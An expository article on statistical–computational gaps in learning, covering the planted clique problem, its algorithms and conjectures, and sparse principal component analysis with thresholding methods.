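# Statistical–computational gaps in learning, and whether human-level cognition could lie behind one

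## What a statistical–computational gap is

A statistical–computational gap is a range of data sizes or signal strengths in which unlimited computation could solve a learning problem, but no known fast algorithm can. Within that range, the data determine the answer, and a learner with enough time could find it by testing every possible explanation and keeping the one that fits. Such gaps appear in the search for a hidden group in a random network, in sparse principal component analysis (finding a direction of high variance that involves only a few of many variables), and in many other problems with large, noisy data. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) treat these gaps as one of the main research directions in their field.

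### How much data, and how much computation

Solving a learning task requires enough examples to determine the answer, and how many are enough depends on the information they carry. Merrill and Tsilivis illustrate this in *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps* with an episode from 1935. Muriel Bristol said she could taste whether the milk had gone into a cup before or after the tea, and the statistician Ronald Fisher asked how many cups she would have to judge correctly before luck became an implausible explanation. The only computation needed here is counting the correct cups, which is trivial. In larger problems, computing the answer from the data may take longer than anyone can wait, so the running time needs its own analysis.

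A learner can have enough data to identify a good rule but too little time to find it by exhaustive search. Suppose the correct rule is one of M candidates, and the learner wants a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples. A candidate that errs more often agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate agrees with all m examples is therefore at most M·e^(−εm), which drops below 1% once m exceeds (ln M + ln 100)/ε. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A rule fixed by 100 yes-or-no choices has 2^100 candidates, yet about 740 examples suffice for an error rate of 10%. Checking those candidates one at a time, at a billion per second, would take about 40 trillion years.

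A gap exists where some amount of data is enough to solve a problem in principle, but nobody has found a fast algorithm that solves it with that amount. A slow exhaustive search does not by itself create a gap, because many problems have structure that lets an algorithm skip the search. School algebra, for example, solves a hundred linear equations without trying out solutions.

*Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* (Servedio, 1998) uses cryptography to construct a simple example of a gap. Each rule is determined by a secret key. A useful example carries an encrypted copy of the key and a small piece of unencrypted information about the rule. Other examples carry neither. A learner with unlimited time can break the encryption, so it needs only one useful example. A fast learner has to collect the unencrypted pieces, and the number of examples it needs for a given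 accuracy is almost proportional to n, the length of each example in bits. The result assumes that one-way permutations exist, meaning scrambling functions that are quick to compute but infeasible to reverse.

Once the fast learner has enough examples, it succeeds. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) distinguish this situation from outright intractability, where no amount of data makes fast learning possible. Pseudorandom functions are intractable in this sense because no fast algorithm can tell them from random functions, even though they are easy to compute. To establish a gap, a researcher has to show that fast learning fails with few examples but works with more.

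### What counts as fast

"Fast" in this field means polynomial time, which means that the running time stays below a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input multiplies the time by a constant factor, four for n² and eight for n³. If the running time is 2^n, adding just one unit of input doubles the time.

A problem can be easy in the formal sense, because a polynomial-time algorithm solves it, and still be infeasible on any real computer. Maleki and colleagues complain that the literature often stops at polynomial-time algorithms that are unusable in practice. Their example is the sum-of-squares method, a powerful family of optimisation procedures with an adjustable "degree". By one estimate they cite, running it at degree 6 on only 100 variables would take about a petabyte of memory.

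Polynomial time is also defined only for a sequence of problems of growing size n, not for a single dataset. A stated rule sets the number of samples, the noise level and the size of the hidden structure for each n. Theorems describe the limit as n goes to infinity, and "with high probability" means with probability tending to 1 in that limit. They usually omit constant factors, and often logarithmic factors too. The theory can therefore place a threshold near the square root of n without determining whether a particular dataset of 10,000 records lies above it.

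### Typical inputs and worst inputs

Statistical–computational gaps concern average-case hardness, meaning difficulty on typical random inputs, because statisticians have random data and need only a method that works on most of it. The standard way to argue that a problem is hard is to show that it is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists believe impossible. But NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must succeed on every input, so it does not show that a problem is hard on typical ones.

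The distinction matters in practice. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, give the example of graph bisection, the task of cutting a network into equal halves with few links between them, which can be hard in the worst case and easy on average. Bandeira, Perry and Wein (2018), in *Notes on computational-to-statistical gaps*, observe that computations on real data often finish far sooner than worst-case theory suggests, because the data were not designed to be difficult.

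NP-hardness is therefore poor evidence of a gap. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) calls it inapplicable to problems where an algorithm need only succeed on most random inputs. Researchers also cannot yet prove hardness unconditionally. Wein (2025) notes in *Computational Complexity of Statistics* that proving no polynomial-time algorithm exists for such a problem would settle P versus NP. The case for hardness on typical inputs has to be indirect.

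In one partial exception, Blanc and colleagues derived a gap from NP-hardness, the first such result in any area. Each rule in their construction hides the solution to a logic puzzle, and each useful example shows the puzzle and one bit of the encoded solution. If solving such puzzles takes exponential time, a fast learner needs a number of examples proportional to n, while a learner with unlimited time needs only a constant number. The argument can use worst-case hardness because the learner must handle every rule in the class, including those that hide the hardest puzzles. Worst-case hardness can't be used this way in the problems statisticians usually study, where the hidden structure is random.

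### Noise with something hidden in it

To study typical inputs, researchers specify a random procedure that generates them. The null distribution is pure noise. For a network, it might take n vertices and link each pair with probability 1/2. The planted distribution starts from the same noise and adds a structure, for instance by choosing k vertices at random and making links among them more likely. If every pair in the group is linked, the group is a clique, which is the best-studied case. Problems of this form are called planted problems. Researchers usually assume that they know the whole procedure, including k, but not which k vertices were chosen. This assumption strengthens a hardness result, because a problem that is hard even when the procedure is known can't become easier without that knowledge.

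Three different tasks go with such a model:

- Detection is telling whether a given input came from the planted or the null distribution. Wein separates strong detection, where the probability of error tends to zero, from weak detection, which only has to beat a random guess by a fixed margin.
- Recovery is identifying the hidden structure itself, here the k vertices, either exactly or approximately.
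- Refutation is proving that a given input contains no such structure. A refutation algorithm answers "no" or "maybe". It must never answer "no" when the structure is present, however unusual the input, and it must answer "no" on most inputs that are pure noise.

An algorithm for exact recovery can normally be used for detection. We run it on the input and check whether the output is a group of the required kind, which it almost never will be on pure noise. A refutation algorithm can also be used for detection if we read "no" as noise and "maybe" as planted. Neither recovery nor refutation is harder in general, since recovery concerns planted inputs and refutation concerns noise.

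The tasks can therefore become feasible at different points, so a claim that a problem is hard needs to specify the task. When the hidden group is large but only slightly denser than its surroundings, counting all the links in the network may reveal that a group exists without identifying its members. Refutation can also be harder than detection and recovery. One example is a random network in which every vertex has d neighbours, with a hidden assignment of k colours that never gives two neighbours the same colour. For large k, Wein reports, detection and partial recovery become easy once d exceeds k², while refutation becomes easy only once d exceeds 4k².

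### Impossible, hard and easy

Most planted problems have a parameter that controls how visible the structure is, such as the number of samples, the size of the hidden group or the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Below the statistical threshold, no method succeeds, whatever its running time, and the problem is called impossible. Above the computational threshold, some polynomial-time algorithm succeeds, and the problem is called easy. The range between the two thresholds is the hard region, and there is no gap if the thresholds coincide.

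The boundaries are not all equally well established. Researchers prove that a region is easy by exhibiting an algorithm and analysing it. They use standard statistical tools to prove that a region is impossible, and they show that the hard region is solvable in principle by analysing an exhaustive search. Nobody has proved that no fast algorithm works in the hard region. Bandeira and colleagues define the computational threshold as the point below which efficient recovery is fundamentally impossible, but nobody can yet prove where that point lies. Wein uses a more cautious definition, as do Maleki and colleagues. It refers to the best polynomial-time algorithms known, so a new algorithm can shrink a hard region or eliminate it.

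Hard regions can be wide. For a clique hidden among a million vertices, the statistical threshold is about 40 members and the computational threshold is on the order of 1,000.

### Why gaps need many unknowns

Statistical theory developed around problems with few unknowns and many observations, where statistical–computational gaps tend not to arise. If the model stays fixed while samples accumulate, the evidence about each unknown keeps growing, and inference approaches perfection. Exhaustive search is also feasible in principle, because the number of candidate answers at a given precision does not change, so the time needed to check them all grows only in proportion to the amount of data.

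Technologies such as genome sequencing changed the setting by recording thousands or millions of features for each subject. In the high-dimensional regime, the number of unknowns grows with the amount of data, so more data need not mean more evidence per unknown. The number of candidate answers grows exponentially, or at least faster than any fixed power of n.

Structure makes inference possible in this regime. If only a few of a million features matter, far fewer observations can suffice. But the learner does not know which few, and the number of possible subsets is enormous. Gaps tend to arise when an assumption like this both reduces the data needed and makes the search combinatorial.

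*High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) examines several estimation problems in which some data entries are missing. It finds evidence of a large gap in estimating an average, but no large gap in linear regression, which predicts one variable from a weighted sum of others. Whether a problem has a gap depends on its details, so researchers have to work it out case by case.

### A short history

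The requirement that learning be computationally feasible goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant observed that people acquire concepts without being programmed, and proposed studying which classes of concepts a machine can learn in a polynomial number of steps. He also gave cryptographic reasons to think that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. In 1989 Blumer and colleagues, who had worked out how many examples learning requires without a time limit, suggested that there might be trade-offs between sample size and computational effort. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron formalized this idea in *Computational Sample Complexity* (1997) by defining the number of examples that suffices for polynomial-time learning and comparing it with the number that suffices without a time limit. They proved that, if one-way functions exist, the ratio between the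 two can be as large as any chosen polynomial. Servedio then obtained large gaps for much simpler rules.

These gaps were in problems constructed to exhibit them, so statisticians had little reason to notice them. Jordan (2013), in *On statistics, computation and scalability*, described computer science and statistics as having developed mostly separately. Chandrasekaran and Jordan (2012), in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs via Convex Relaxation*, observed that computer scientists see more data as a burden, while statisticians see it as an asset. They showed that in some estimation problems, extra data makes it possible to reach the same accuracy with less computation. The subject entered mainstream statistics in 2013, when Berthet and Rigollet gave evidence of a gap in sparse principal component analysis, a problem statisticians already cared about.

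The same questions apply on a larger scale to human thinking. The text, images and other records that people produce may contain enough information to determine how to think as humans do. Could any feasible learner learn that ability from them, or does human-level cognition lie in a hard region?

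## Finding a hidden clique in a random graph

The planted clique problem is the standard example of a statistical–computational gap. It starts with a random graph on n vertices, in which each pair is linked independently with probability 1/2. Then k of the vertices are chosen at random and every missing link among them is added, so that they form a clique. An algorithm receives the graph and k, and must detect the clique or recover its members. Jerrum (1992) and Kučera (1995) introduced the problem. Wein remarks that it became popular largely because of its connections with other problems, and that sparse principal component analysis is closer to real data.

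### The largest clique that chance produces

A random graph already contains cliques, and a planted one stands out only if it is larger than those. A given set of k vertices has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so it forms a clique by chance with probability 2^(−k(k−1)/2). There are at most n^k such sets. The expected number of natural k-cliques is therefore at most

n^k · 2^(−k(k−1)/2) = 2^(k·(log₂ n − (k−1)/2)).

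The exponent turns negative once k exceeds 2 log₂ n + 1. For k = (2 + ε) log₂ n, with any fixed ε > 0, the expected number of natural cliques of size k tends to zero, and so does the probability that one exists. A planted clique of this size is then the largest in the graph, so an algorithm that finds the largest clique solves both detection and recovery.

Mao (2025), in *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs*, works through this argument and proves a converse for detection. If k is at most (2 − ε) log₂ n, no test beats a random guess by a fixed margin, however long it runs. Natural cliques of that size are so common that planting one more barely changes the distribution. The statistical threshold for detection is therefore 2 log₂ n. Researchers expect recovery to be impossible below this threshold too, although Wein knows of no proof.

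With a million vertices, the largest natural clique almost certainly has 33 vertices, fewer than the 40 or so predicted by the leading-order formula 2 log₂ n. The exact expected number of cliques is about 4 × 10^16 for 30 vertices, about 130 for 33, and 0.0004 for 34. The formula overestimates the size because it approximates the number of k-vertex sets as n^k, which counts each set once for every order in which its vertices could be listed. The overestimate becomes small relative to log₂ n only when n is enormous.

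### Exhaustive search

The obvious algorithm checks every set of slightly more than 2 log₂ n vertices and reports any clique it finds. A clique of that size can't arise by chance alone, so it must overlap with the planted one. The number of sets, and therefore the running time, is n raised to a power of order log n. This running time is called quasi-polynomial: it grows faster than any fixed power of n, but far more slowly than 2^n.

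A graph with a million vertices has about 3 × 10^165 sets of 34 vertices. A better search than checking them all starts from single vertices and extends only the sets that are still cliques. Cliques are most numerous at about half the maximum size, and the million-vertex random graph still has about 4 × 10^46 cliques of 16 vertices. *Cliques, Quasi-Cliques, and Bicliques in Random Graphs* (Le, Pavan and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time of this search on n vertices as n^(½ log₂ n). Nobody knows a faster way to find the largest clique in a random graph.

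A greedy method is fast but stops early. It picks a vertex, then a neighbour of that vertex, then a vertex linked to both, and so on. Each pick halves the remaining candidates, so the method runs out of them after about log₂ n picks and finds a clique half the size of the largest natural one. In 1976 Karp asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could do better by any fixed percentage, and the question is still open. Le and colleagues find cliques of (1 + η) log₂ n vertices in time n^((η²/2) log₂ n), which for small η is much faster than exhaustive search but still not polynomial. Planting a clique of a few hundred members in the million-vertex graph does not help the greedy method, because its first picks almost always fall outside the planted clique.

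### Counting links

A fast algorithm can find larger planted cliques. The simplest method uses the degree of each vertex, meaning its number of links. An ordinary vertex has about n/2 links, with a standard deviation of √n/2. A clique member is linked to all k − 1 other members, instead of the half expected by chance, so its degree is about k/2 higher. The highest of n ordinary degrees lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. Clique members therefore have higher degrees than all other vertices once k reaches a constant times √(n log n). Kučera's algorithm takes the k vertices of highest degree, which requires time proportional to n², the size of the input.

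At k = √n, degrees are not enough to identify the clique. In the million-vertex graph, belonging to a clique of 1,000 adds about 500 links to a vertex, which is only one standard deviation of the degree. Nearly 160,000 ordinary vertices have more links than the average clique member, so the vertices with the highest degrees are almost all ordinary. The clique would need close to 9,000 members for degrees to separate the two groups cleanly.

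Detecting whether a graph contains a planted clique is easier than finding the clique. Planting one adds about k²/4 links to the graph, and the total number of links has a standard deviation of about 0.35n. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 1,000, the surplus is 250,000 and the standard deviation about 354,000. Guessing "planted" whenever the total is above the midpoint between the two averages is then right about 64% of the time. For k = 100, the surplus is only 2,500 and the success rate falls to 50.1%. This small advantage over chance, of order k²/n, never vanishes, so a conjecture that detection is hard has to allow for it.

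### Using the whole matrix

Counting degrees treats each vertex separately, whereas an eigenvector combines information from the whole graph. Write the graph as an n × n matrix with +1 for every linked pair and −1 for every unlinked pair. An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor. For pure noise, the largest eigenvalue is about 2√n. A planted clique adds a k × k block of +1s, which alone would have an eigenvalue of k. By a standard result on random matrices, the clique produces a separate top eigenvalue near k + n/k once k exceeds √n. Below that point, the top eigenvalue is about the same as for pure noise. In the million-vertex graph, a clique of 2,000 gives a top eigenvalue of about 2,500, compared with 2,000 for noise.

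Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov (1998) turned this into a recovery algorithm. They used a matrix with 1 for a link and 0 for no link. Its first eigenvector reflects the overall density of links, and its second reveals the clique. Their algorithm takes the k vertices with the largest entries in the second eigenvector, then keeps every vertex in the graph linked to at least three quarters of them. The second step removes non-members and adds members that the first step missed.

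The method lowers the required clique size from order √(n log n), which degree counting needs, to order √n. The proof covers cliques of at least 10√n vertices and gives a running time of order n³. For a graph with a million vertices, 10√n is 10,000, more than degree counting requires, so the proven advantage appears only in larger graphs. Part of the factor 10 comes from the proof. Kunisky and Mao (2026) point out in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that the largest eigenvalue is enough to detect cliques of size √n and above.

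### Boosting from a small seed

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov also showed how to find cliques of λ√n members for any fixed λ > 0. Their method guesses s members of the clique and searches only among the vertices linked to all of them. If the guess is right, the rest of the clique remains but only about one in 2^s of the other vertices does, which leaves about n/2^s vertices in total. The clique's size relative to the square root of the number of vertices therefore grows by a factor of about 2^(s/2), and a large enough s makes the clique detectable by the eigenvector method.

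Suppose the million-vertex graph contains a hidden clique of 500 vertices, half the square root of n. Any two members have about 250,000 common neighbours, including the other 498 members. The square root of 250,000 is 500, so restricting the search to these neighbours raises the ratio of clique size to the square root of the number of vertices from 0.5 to about 1. The algorithm has no known members to start from, but it can try random pairs, about one in 4 million of which lies inside the clique. If a pair is wrong, the search finds no large clique and the algorithm can try another.

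A random seed of s vertices lies in a clique of order √n with probability of order n^(−s/2), so boosting multiplies the running time by about n^(s/2). For a fixed λ, the necessary s is also fixed and the total stays polynomial, though its exponent rises as λ falls. Boosting can therefore make the constant in front of √n arbitrarily small. For a clique of n^(1/2−ε) members, the ratio has to rise by a factor of n^ε, which takes a seed of about 2ε log₂ n vertices. The number of seeds to try is then n to a power of order log n, so boosting cannot lower the power of n in the clique size and remain polynomial.

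### Message passing

Deshpande and Montanari (2015) found smaller cliques without a slow search over seeds. Their algorithm estimates how likely each vertex is to belong to the clique, and in every round it updates each estimate using all the others. A link to a probable member raises the estimate, and a missing link lowers it, because all clique members are linked to each other. When the algorithm passes information from one vertex to another, it leaves out what the second vertex sent in the previous round, so that the same evidence isn't counted twice. After some rounds, the estimates for clique members become higher than the rest, and a clean-up step then identifies the clique exactly.

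Deshpande and Montanari's algorithm works for cliques of at least √(n/e) members, where e is the base of natural logarithms. That is about 0.61√n, or 607 members in a graph with a million vertices. The running time is of order n² log n, a factor of log n more than the time needed to read the input. They asked whether √(n/e) has a deeper computational meaning or is specific to their algorithm.

Researchers have also tried semidefinite programming (a form of optimisation over matrices), repeated pruning of low-degree vertices, and a version of gradient descent. All of these find cliques of order √n, but none finds cliques of smaller order. The methods have little in common, so their shared limit is some reason to suspect that the obstacle lies in the problem itself.

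### Trading running time for clique size

Kunisky and Mao ask how small a clique an algorithm can find when its running time is limited to a given power of n. Their answer is based on counting patterns. Each linked pair of vertices gets the sign +1, and each unlinked pair gets −1. A small pattern with v vertices, such as a triangle, is placed on the graph in every possible way. For each placement, the signs along the pattern's edges are multiplied, and the products are added up. In a purely random graph, each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the sum of about n^v products fluctuates around zero by about n^(v/2). With a planted clique of k vertices, the roughly k^v placements inside it all contribute +1.

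For k = λ√n, the ratio of this signal to the noise is λ^v. Below λ = 1 a larger pattern only makes the ratio worse. Kunisky and Mao get around this by adding up the results for a whole family of patterns. If the family has N patterns on v numbered vertices, the signal grows in proportion to N. The noise grows more slowly, because different patterns fluctuate independently. Patterns that differ only in their numbering repeat the same sum, and allowing for that, the square of the signal-to-noise ratio comes to

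(N / v!) · λ^(2v).

If N grows like c^v · v!, this equals (cλ²)^v, which increases with v when λ exceeds 1/√c. A richer family has a larger c, so it can reveal a smaller clique.

For trees, meaning connected patterns without loops, c equals e and the limit is 1/√e, or about 0.61. This is Deshpande and Montanari's threshold. Specialists already understood their message-passing algorithm as a way of counting signed trees, and the calculation explains where the number comes from. The next family has treewidth at most 2, where treewidth measures how far a pattern departs from a tree. For this family, c is about 9.07 and the limit falls to 0.332.

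Trying every placement of a pattern is slow, so Kunisky and Mao colour the graph's vertices at random and count only the placements in which the pattern's vertices all have different colours. If the pattern is close to a tree, an algorithm can build up this count piece by piece in about n^(t+1) time, where t is the pattern's treewidth. They speed up the count further with fast matrix multiplication, and combine tree counting with boosting so that one multiplication handles many seeds. The table gives their results for randomised algorithms. An exponent of 3 means a running time of about n³.

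| Clique size divided by √n | Members when n = 1,000,000 | Exponent, earlier methods | Exponent, new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6066 | 607 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.4289 | 429 | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| 0.3320 | 332 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.3033 | 303 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.2145 | 215 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.1517 | 152 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| 0.1073 | 107 | 4.50 | 3.72 |
| 0.0759 | 76 | 5.00 | 4.20 |

The two entries of 2.37 now drop to 2.25. They used the best known exponent of matrix multiplication as of September 2026, but in October OpenAI released a proof that n × n matrices can be multiplied in time of about n^2.25. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the result among those formalised in the proof checker Lean, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) followed within weeks.

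Kunisky and Mao had also noted that if the exponent of matrix multiplication were 2, as many expected, their method would find cliques of size 0.332√n in nearly the time it takes to read the graph. That would have shown that the fastest algorithms can find cliques smaller than √(n/e). In a preprint of 24 November, OpenAI argues that the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that a computer has checked part of the proof. If the whole proof holds, faster matrix multiplication cannot bring Kunisky and Mao's method down to nearly linear time. Deshpande and Montanari's question remains open.

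The guarantees hold in the limit of large n. The proof covers patterns of at most log n/(5 log log n) vertices. In a graph with a million vertices, that is about one vertex, too few for a pattern to have any edges. Patterns of ten vertices would need a graph with more than 10^120 vertices. The member counts in the table therefore show the scale of the cliques, but they are not guarantees for a real network of that size.

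The new algorithms do not change the order of the computational threshold. For small λ the exponent is about log₂(1/λ) + 0.98, so halving the clique size still multiplies the running time by roughly n. Kunisky and Mao also show that counts of large enough families of patterns would separate planted from random graphs even below √n, at k = n^(1/2−ε). A simple example is the number of cliques with (2 + ε) log₂ n vertices, which is almost always zero in a purely random graph. Nobody knows how to compute these counts quickly.

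### The planted clique conjecture

The planted clique conjecture holds that no polynomial-time algorithm can find planted cliques much smaller than √n. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2025), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, call it the oldest and arguably the best-studied conjecture in average-case complexity. Researchers use several versions:

- The search version concerns recovery. For every fixed α between 0 and 1/2, and k = n^(1/2−α), no randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds the clique with probability 1/2 once n is large.
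- The decision version concerns detection. No such algorithm tells planted from purely random graphs with an advantage of 1/3, where the advantage is the difference between its chances of answering "planted" on the two kinds of graph.
- Stronger versions rule out some running times beyond polynomial, such as n^((log n)^α) for some α between 0 and 1. Exhaustive search sets a ceiling on how strong they can be, since it always succeeds in time n to the order of log n.
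- The refutation version says that no fast algorithm can prove, for most random graphs, that they contain no clique of n^(1/2−α) vertices.

The decision version looks like the stronger assumption, because detection could be easy while recovery is hard. Much of the work that builds on planted clique assumes the decision version. Earlier proofs linking it to the search version either required a detector that almost never errs or made the clique considerably smaller. *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* (Hirahara and Shimizu, 2024) closed this gap by proving that eleven statements, including the search and decision versions, are either all true or all false.

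Several of the eleven forms of the conjecture concern how often an algorithm has to succeed. If any fast algorithm finds cliques of size n^(1/2−α), for some fixed α, with a probability of only 1/n^100, then all eleven are false. The same follows if a fast algorithm finds just slightly more than 2 log₂ n of the clique's vertices. So if a fast algorithm succeeds on a small but noticeable share of graphs, another fast algorithm succeeds on nearly all of them.

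Counting links gives a detector an advantage of order k²/n. The equivalence also shows that the conjecture is true exactly when no fast algorithm improves on this by a factor of n^γ, for any fixed γ above zero. This holds in a variant of the model in which each vertex joins the clique independently with probability k/n. A paper from 2022 relied on a version of the conjecture in which the advantage stays below 1/n. Hirahara and Shimizu point out that counting links refutes this version, and they give a weaker one that repairs the paper's results.

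Another of the equivalent statements does not involve random graphs. It is that finding a large clique is hard in the worst case among graphs that have no short description, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the graph itself can print it. For graphs in general, finding even a rough approximation to the largest clique is NP-hard. According to Hirahara and Shimizu, the restriction to graphs without short descriptions is the only essential difference between the planted clique conjecture and the widely held belief that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms. They count this as new evidence for the conjecture. It does bring the conjecture closer to a better-established belief, but no proof rules out that the restriction makes the problem easy.

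A fast algorithm for refutation, which means proving that a graph has no clique of this size, would disprove the conjecture. But refutation could remain hard even if the conjecture failed, because a fast algorithm for finding planted cliques would not necessarily yield one for refutation.

### Where the conjecture stands

As of December 2026, the conjecture has been neither proved nor refuted. Kunisky and Mao, writing in September, and Le and colleagues still know of no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques of smaller order than √n. A proof would also settle P versus NP, which remains open according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The post uses cliques to explain P versus NP. Nobody knows a way to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

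One argument for the worst-case hardness of finding cliques failed in October 2026, when OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis by giving a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. If true, it would have meant that finding a clique of k vertices in an arbitrary n-vertex graph takes time of about n^k, up to a constant factor in the exponent. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) stresses that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true. The refutation doesn't give a faster way to find planted cliques, but it shows that an assumption can look safe for more than twenty-five years and still be false. The case for the planted clique conjecture rests partly on decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm too, and partly on proofs that particular families of algorithms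 fail.

Some researchers have studied versions of the problem in which an adversary controls part of the graph. An early method based on semidefinite programming still finds cliques of order √n if the adversary deletes links outside the clique, as *Exact recovery of planted cliques in semi-random graphs* (2020) recounts. In a harsher model, the adversary decides every link among the vertices outside the clique and can build decoy cliques there, so the algorithm has to return a short list of candidates that includes the planted clique. *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property* (2024) explains that the statistical threshold rises to about √n in this model, and *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that works from order √(n log n). The gap nearly disappears because the adversary makes the problem harder even for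 algorithms with unlimited computation. If the adversary instead chooses where in a random graph to put the clique, *How to hide a clique?* (2020) shows that the problem stays easy for some settings and becomes NP-hard for others.

*Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (Havlicek, Docter and Khot, 2026) reports that no fast quantum algorithm is known for detecting cliques of n^(1/2−ε) vertices. Quantum algorithms for related problems run faster than their classical counterparts but need the same signal strength. The conjecture that no fast quantum algorithm can detect cliques this small is not known to follow from the classical one.

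If the conjecture is true, it is useful for cryptography, because encryption requires problems that are hard on typical inputs. Ghosal and colleagues construct a public-key encryption scheme, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Its security rests on one of the stronger versions of the planted clique conjecture and on a second assumption, about solving noisy linear equations with only a few unknowns each. Neither assumption was previously known to be enough for public-key encryption by itself.

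## Sparse principal component analysis and how hardness is carried from one problem to another

The planted clique conjecture holds that no fast algorithm finds cliques much smaller than √n. Statisticians rarely need to find cliques, but the conjecture has consequences for problems they do work on, the best known of which is sparse principal component analysis.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which data vary most. Suppose the data record p variables for each of m people, with each variable shifted to average zero. The covariance matrix Σ is a p × p table whose entry for two variables is the average product of their values, so its diagonal holds the variance of each variable. A direction u is a list of p weights whose squares add up to 1, and the variance of the data along it is uᵀΣu. The direction of greatest variance is the top eigenvector of Σ, which standard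 software computes quickly. If students' marks in ten subjects mostly rise and fall together, this direction gives all ten subjects similar weights, as an average does.

PCA becomes unreliable when there are more variables than samples. It also gives some weight to every variable, so a component built from a million genetic markers is hard to interpret. Johnstone and Lu proposed sparse PCA in 2004 to make PCA reliable in high dimensions (Brennan and Bresler, 2019, *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*). The method assumes that the important direction involves only a few variables. Researchers have since used it on gene expression, heart recordings and images.

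### A hidden sparse direction

In the standard model, each of m samples is a list of p numbers. Under the null distribution, these numbers are independent standard normal noise. Under the planted distribution, each sample is the same kind of noise plus √θ·g·v. The hidden direction v has only k nonzero entries, each +1/√k or −1/√k, and g is a standard normal number drawn separately for each sample. The variance is therefore 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so θ is the signal strength. The task is to detect or recover v.

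The extra variance is spread evenly over the k active variables. Each has variance 1 + θ/k instead of 1, and any two have a covariance of θ/k or −θ/k instead of 0. With k = 100 and θ = 1, each of these differences is only 0.01 in size.

The table gives the number of samples each approach needs, leaving out constant factors. The last column is for a million variables, 100 of them active, with θ = 1.

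| Approach | Samples needed | p = 1,000,000, k = 100, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | k ln p / θ² | 1,400 |
| Best known fast methods | k² ln p / θ² | 138,000 |
| Ordinary PCA | p / θ² | 1,000,000 |

Exhaustive search finds the direction of greatest variance within every set of k variables and keeps the best one. In pure noise, the measured variance along a single direction differs from the true value of 1 by about 1/√m. Over M candidate directions, the largest error grows to about √(ln M / m), and ln M is at most k ln p. The search can therefore detect the hidden direction once θ exceeds about √(k ln p / m), which gives the first row of the table. There are about 10^442 sets of 100 variables, too many to search.

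Ordinary PCA is fast but picks up spurious structure in noise. With 138,000 samples of a million pure-noise variables, the top eigenvalue of the measured covariance matrix is about 13.6, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. That is large enough to hide a real direction with variance 2. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché showed that a hidden direction produces a separate top eigenvalue only once m exceeds p/θ², where m is the number of samples, p is the number of variables and θ is the direction's variance above 1.

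### Thresholding

Fast methods do better by using the fact that v is sparse. The simplest is diagonal thresholding, which looks at one variable at a time:

1. Compute the variance of each variable over the m samples.
2. Keep the k variables with the highest variance and discard the rest.
3. Run ordinary PCA on the variables that remain.

An active variable has an extra variance of θ/k. With m samples, the measured variance of an inactive variable fluctuates by about √(2/m), and the highest of p such measurements is about 2√(ln p / m) above 1. The active variables can be told apart once θ/k exceeds this, so the method needs about 4k² ln p / θ² samples. In the example that is about 550,000, four times the figure in the table, because the table leaves out constants.

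Covariance thresholding also uses the relations between variables. As described in *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026), it computes the whole covariance matrix, sets entries smaller in absolute value than a chosen threshold to zero, and takes the top eigenvector of the resulting matrix. With the example's 138,000 samples, the sample covariance of two unrelated variables fluctuates around zero by about 0.0027, while the true covariance of two active variables has an absolute value of 0.01. A threshold of 0.008 removes 99.7% of the noise entries but only about a quarter of the entries between active variables.

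Billions of noise entries survive, but they are scattered over the matrix and do not reinforce one another. The surviving entries between active variables all fit a single direction. In a rough calculation, after subtracting 1 from the diagonal, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining noise is about 0.97, while the active variables produce an eigenvalue of about 1.1. The hidden direction therefore has the largest eigenvalue, with far fewer samples than ordinary PCA needs to find it.

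Covariance thresholding relies on the simple background noise in this model. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* constructs a more complicated covariance matrix for which removing the small entries changes the top eigenvector, so the method returns the wrong direction.

Berthet and Rigollet analysed a third fast method, based on semidefinite programming. Searching for the best sparse direction u is equivalent to searching over matrices of the form uuᵀ. Their method searches the wider set of matrices Z that have no negative eigenvalues, diagonal entries that add up to 1, and entries whose absolute values add up to at most k. This makes the problem convex, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. This method too needs on the order of k² log p samples.

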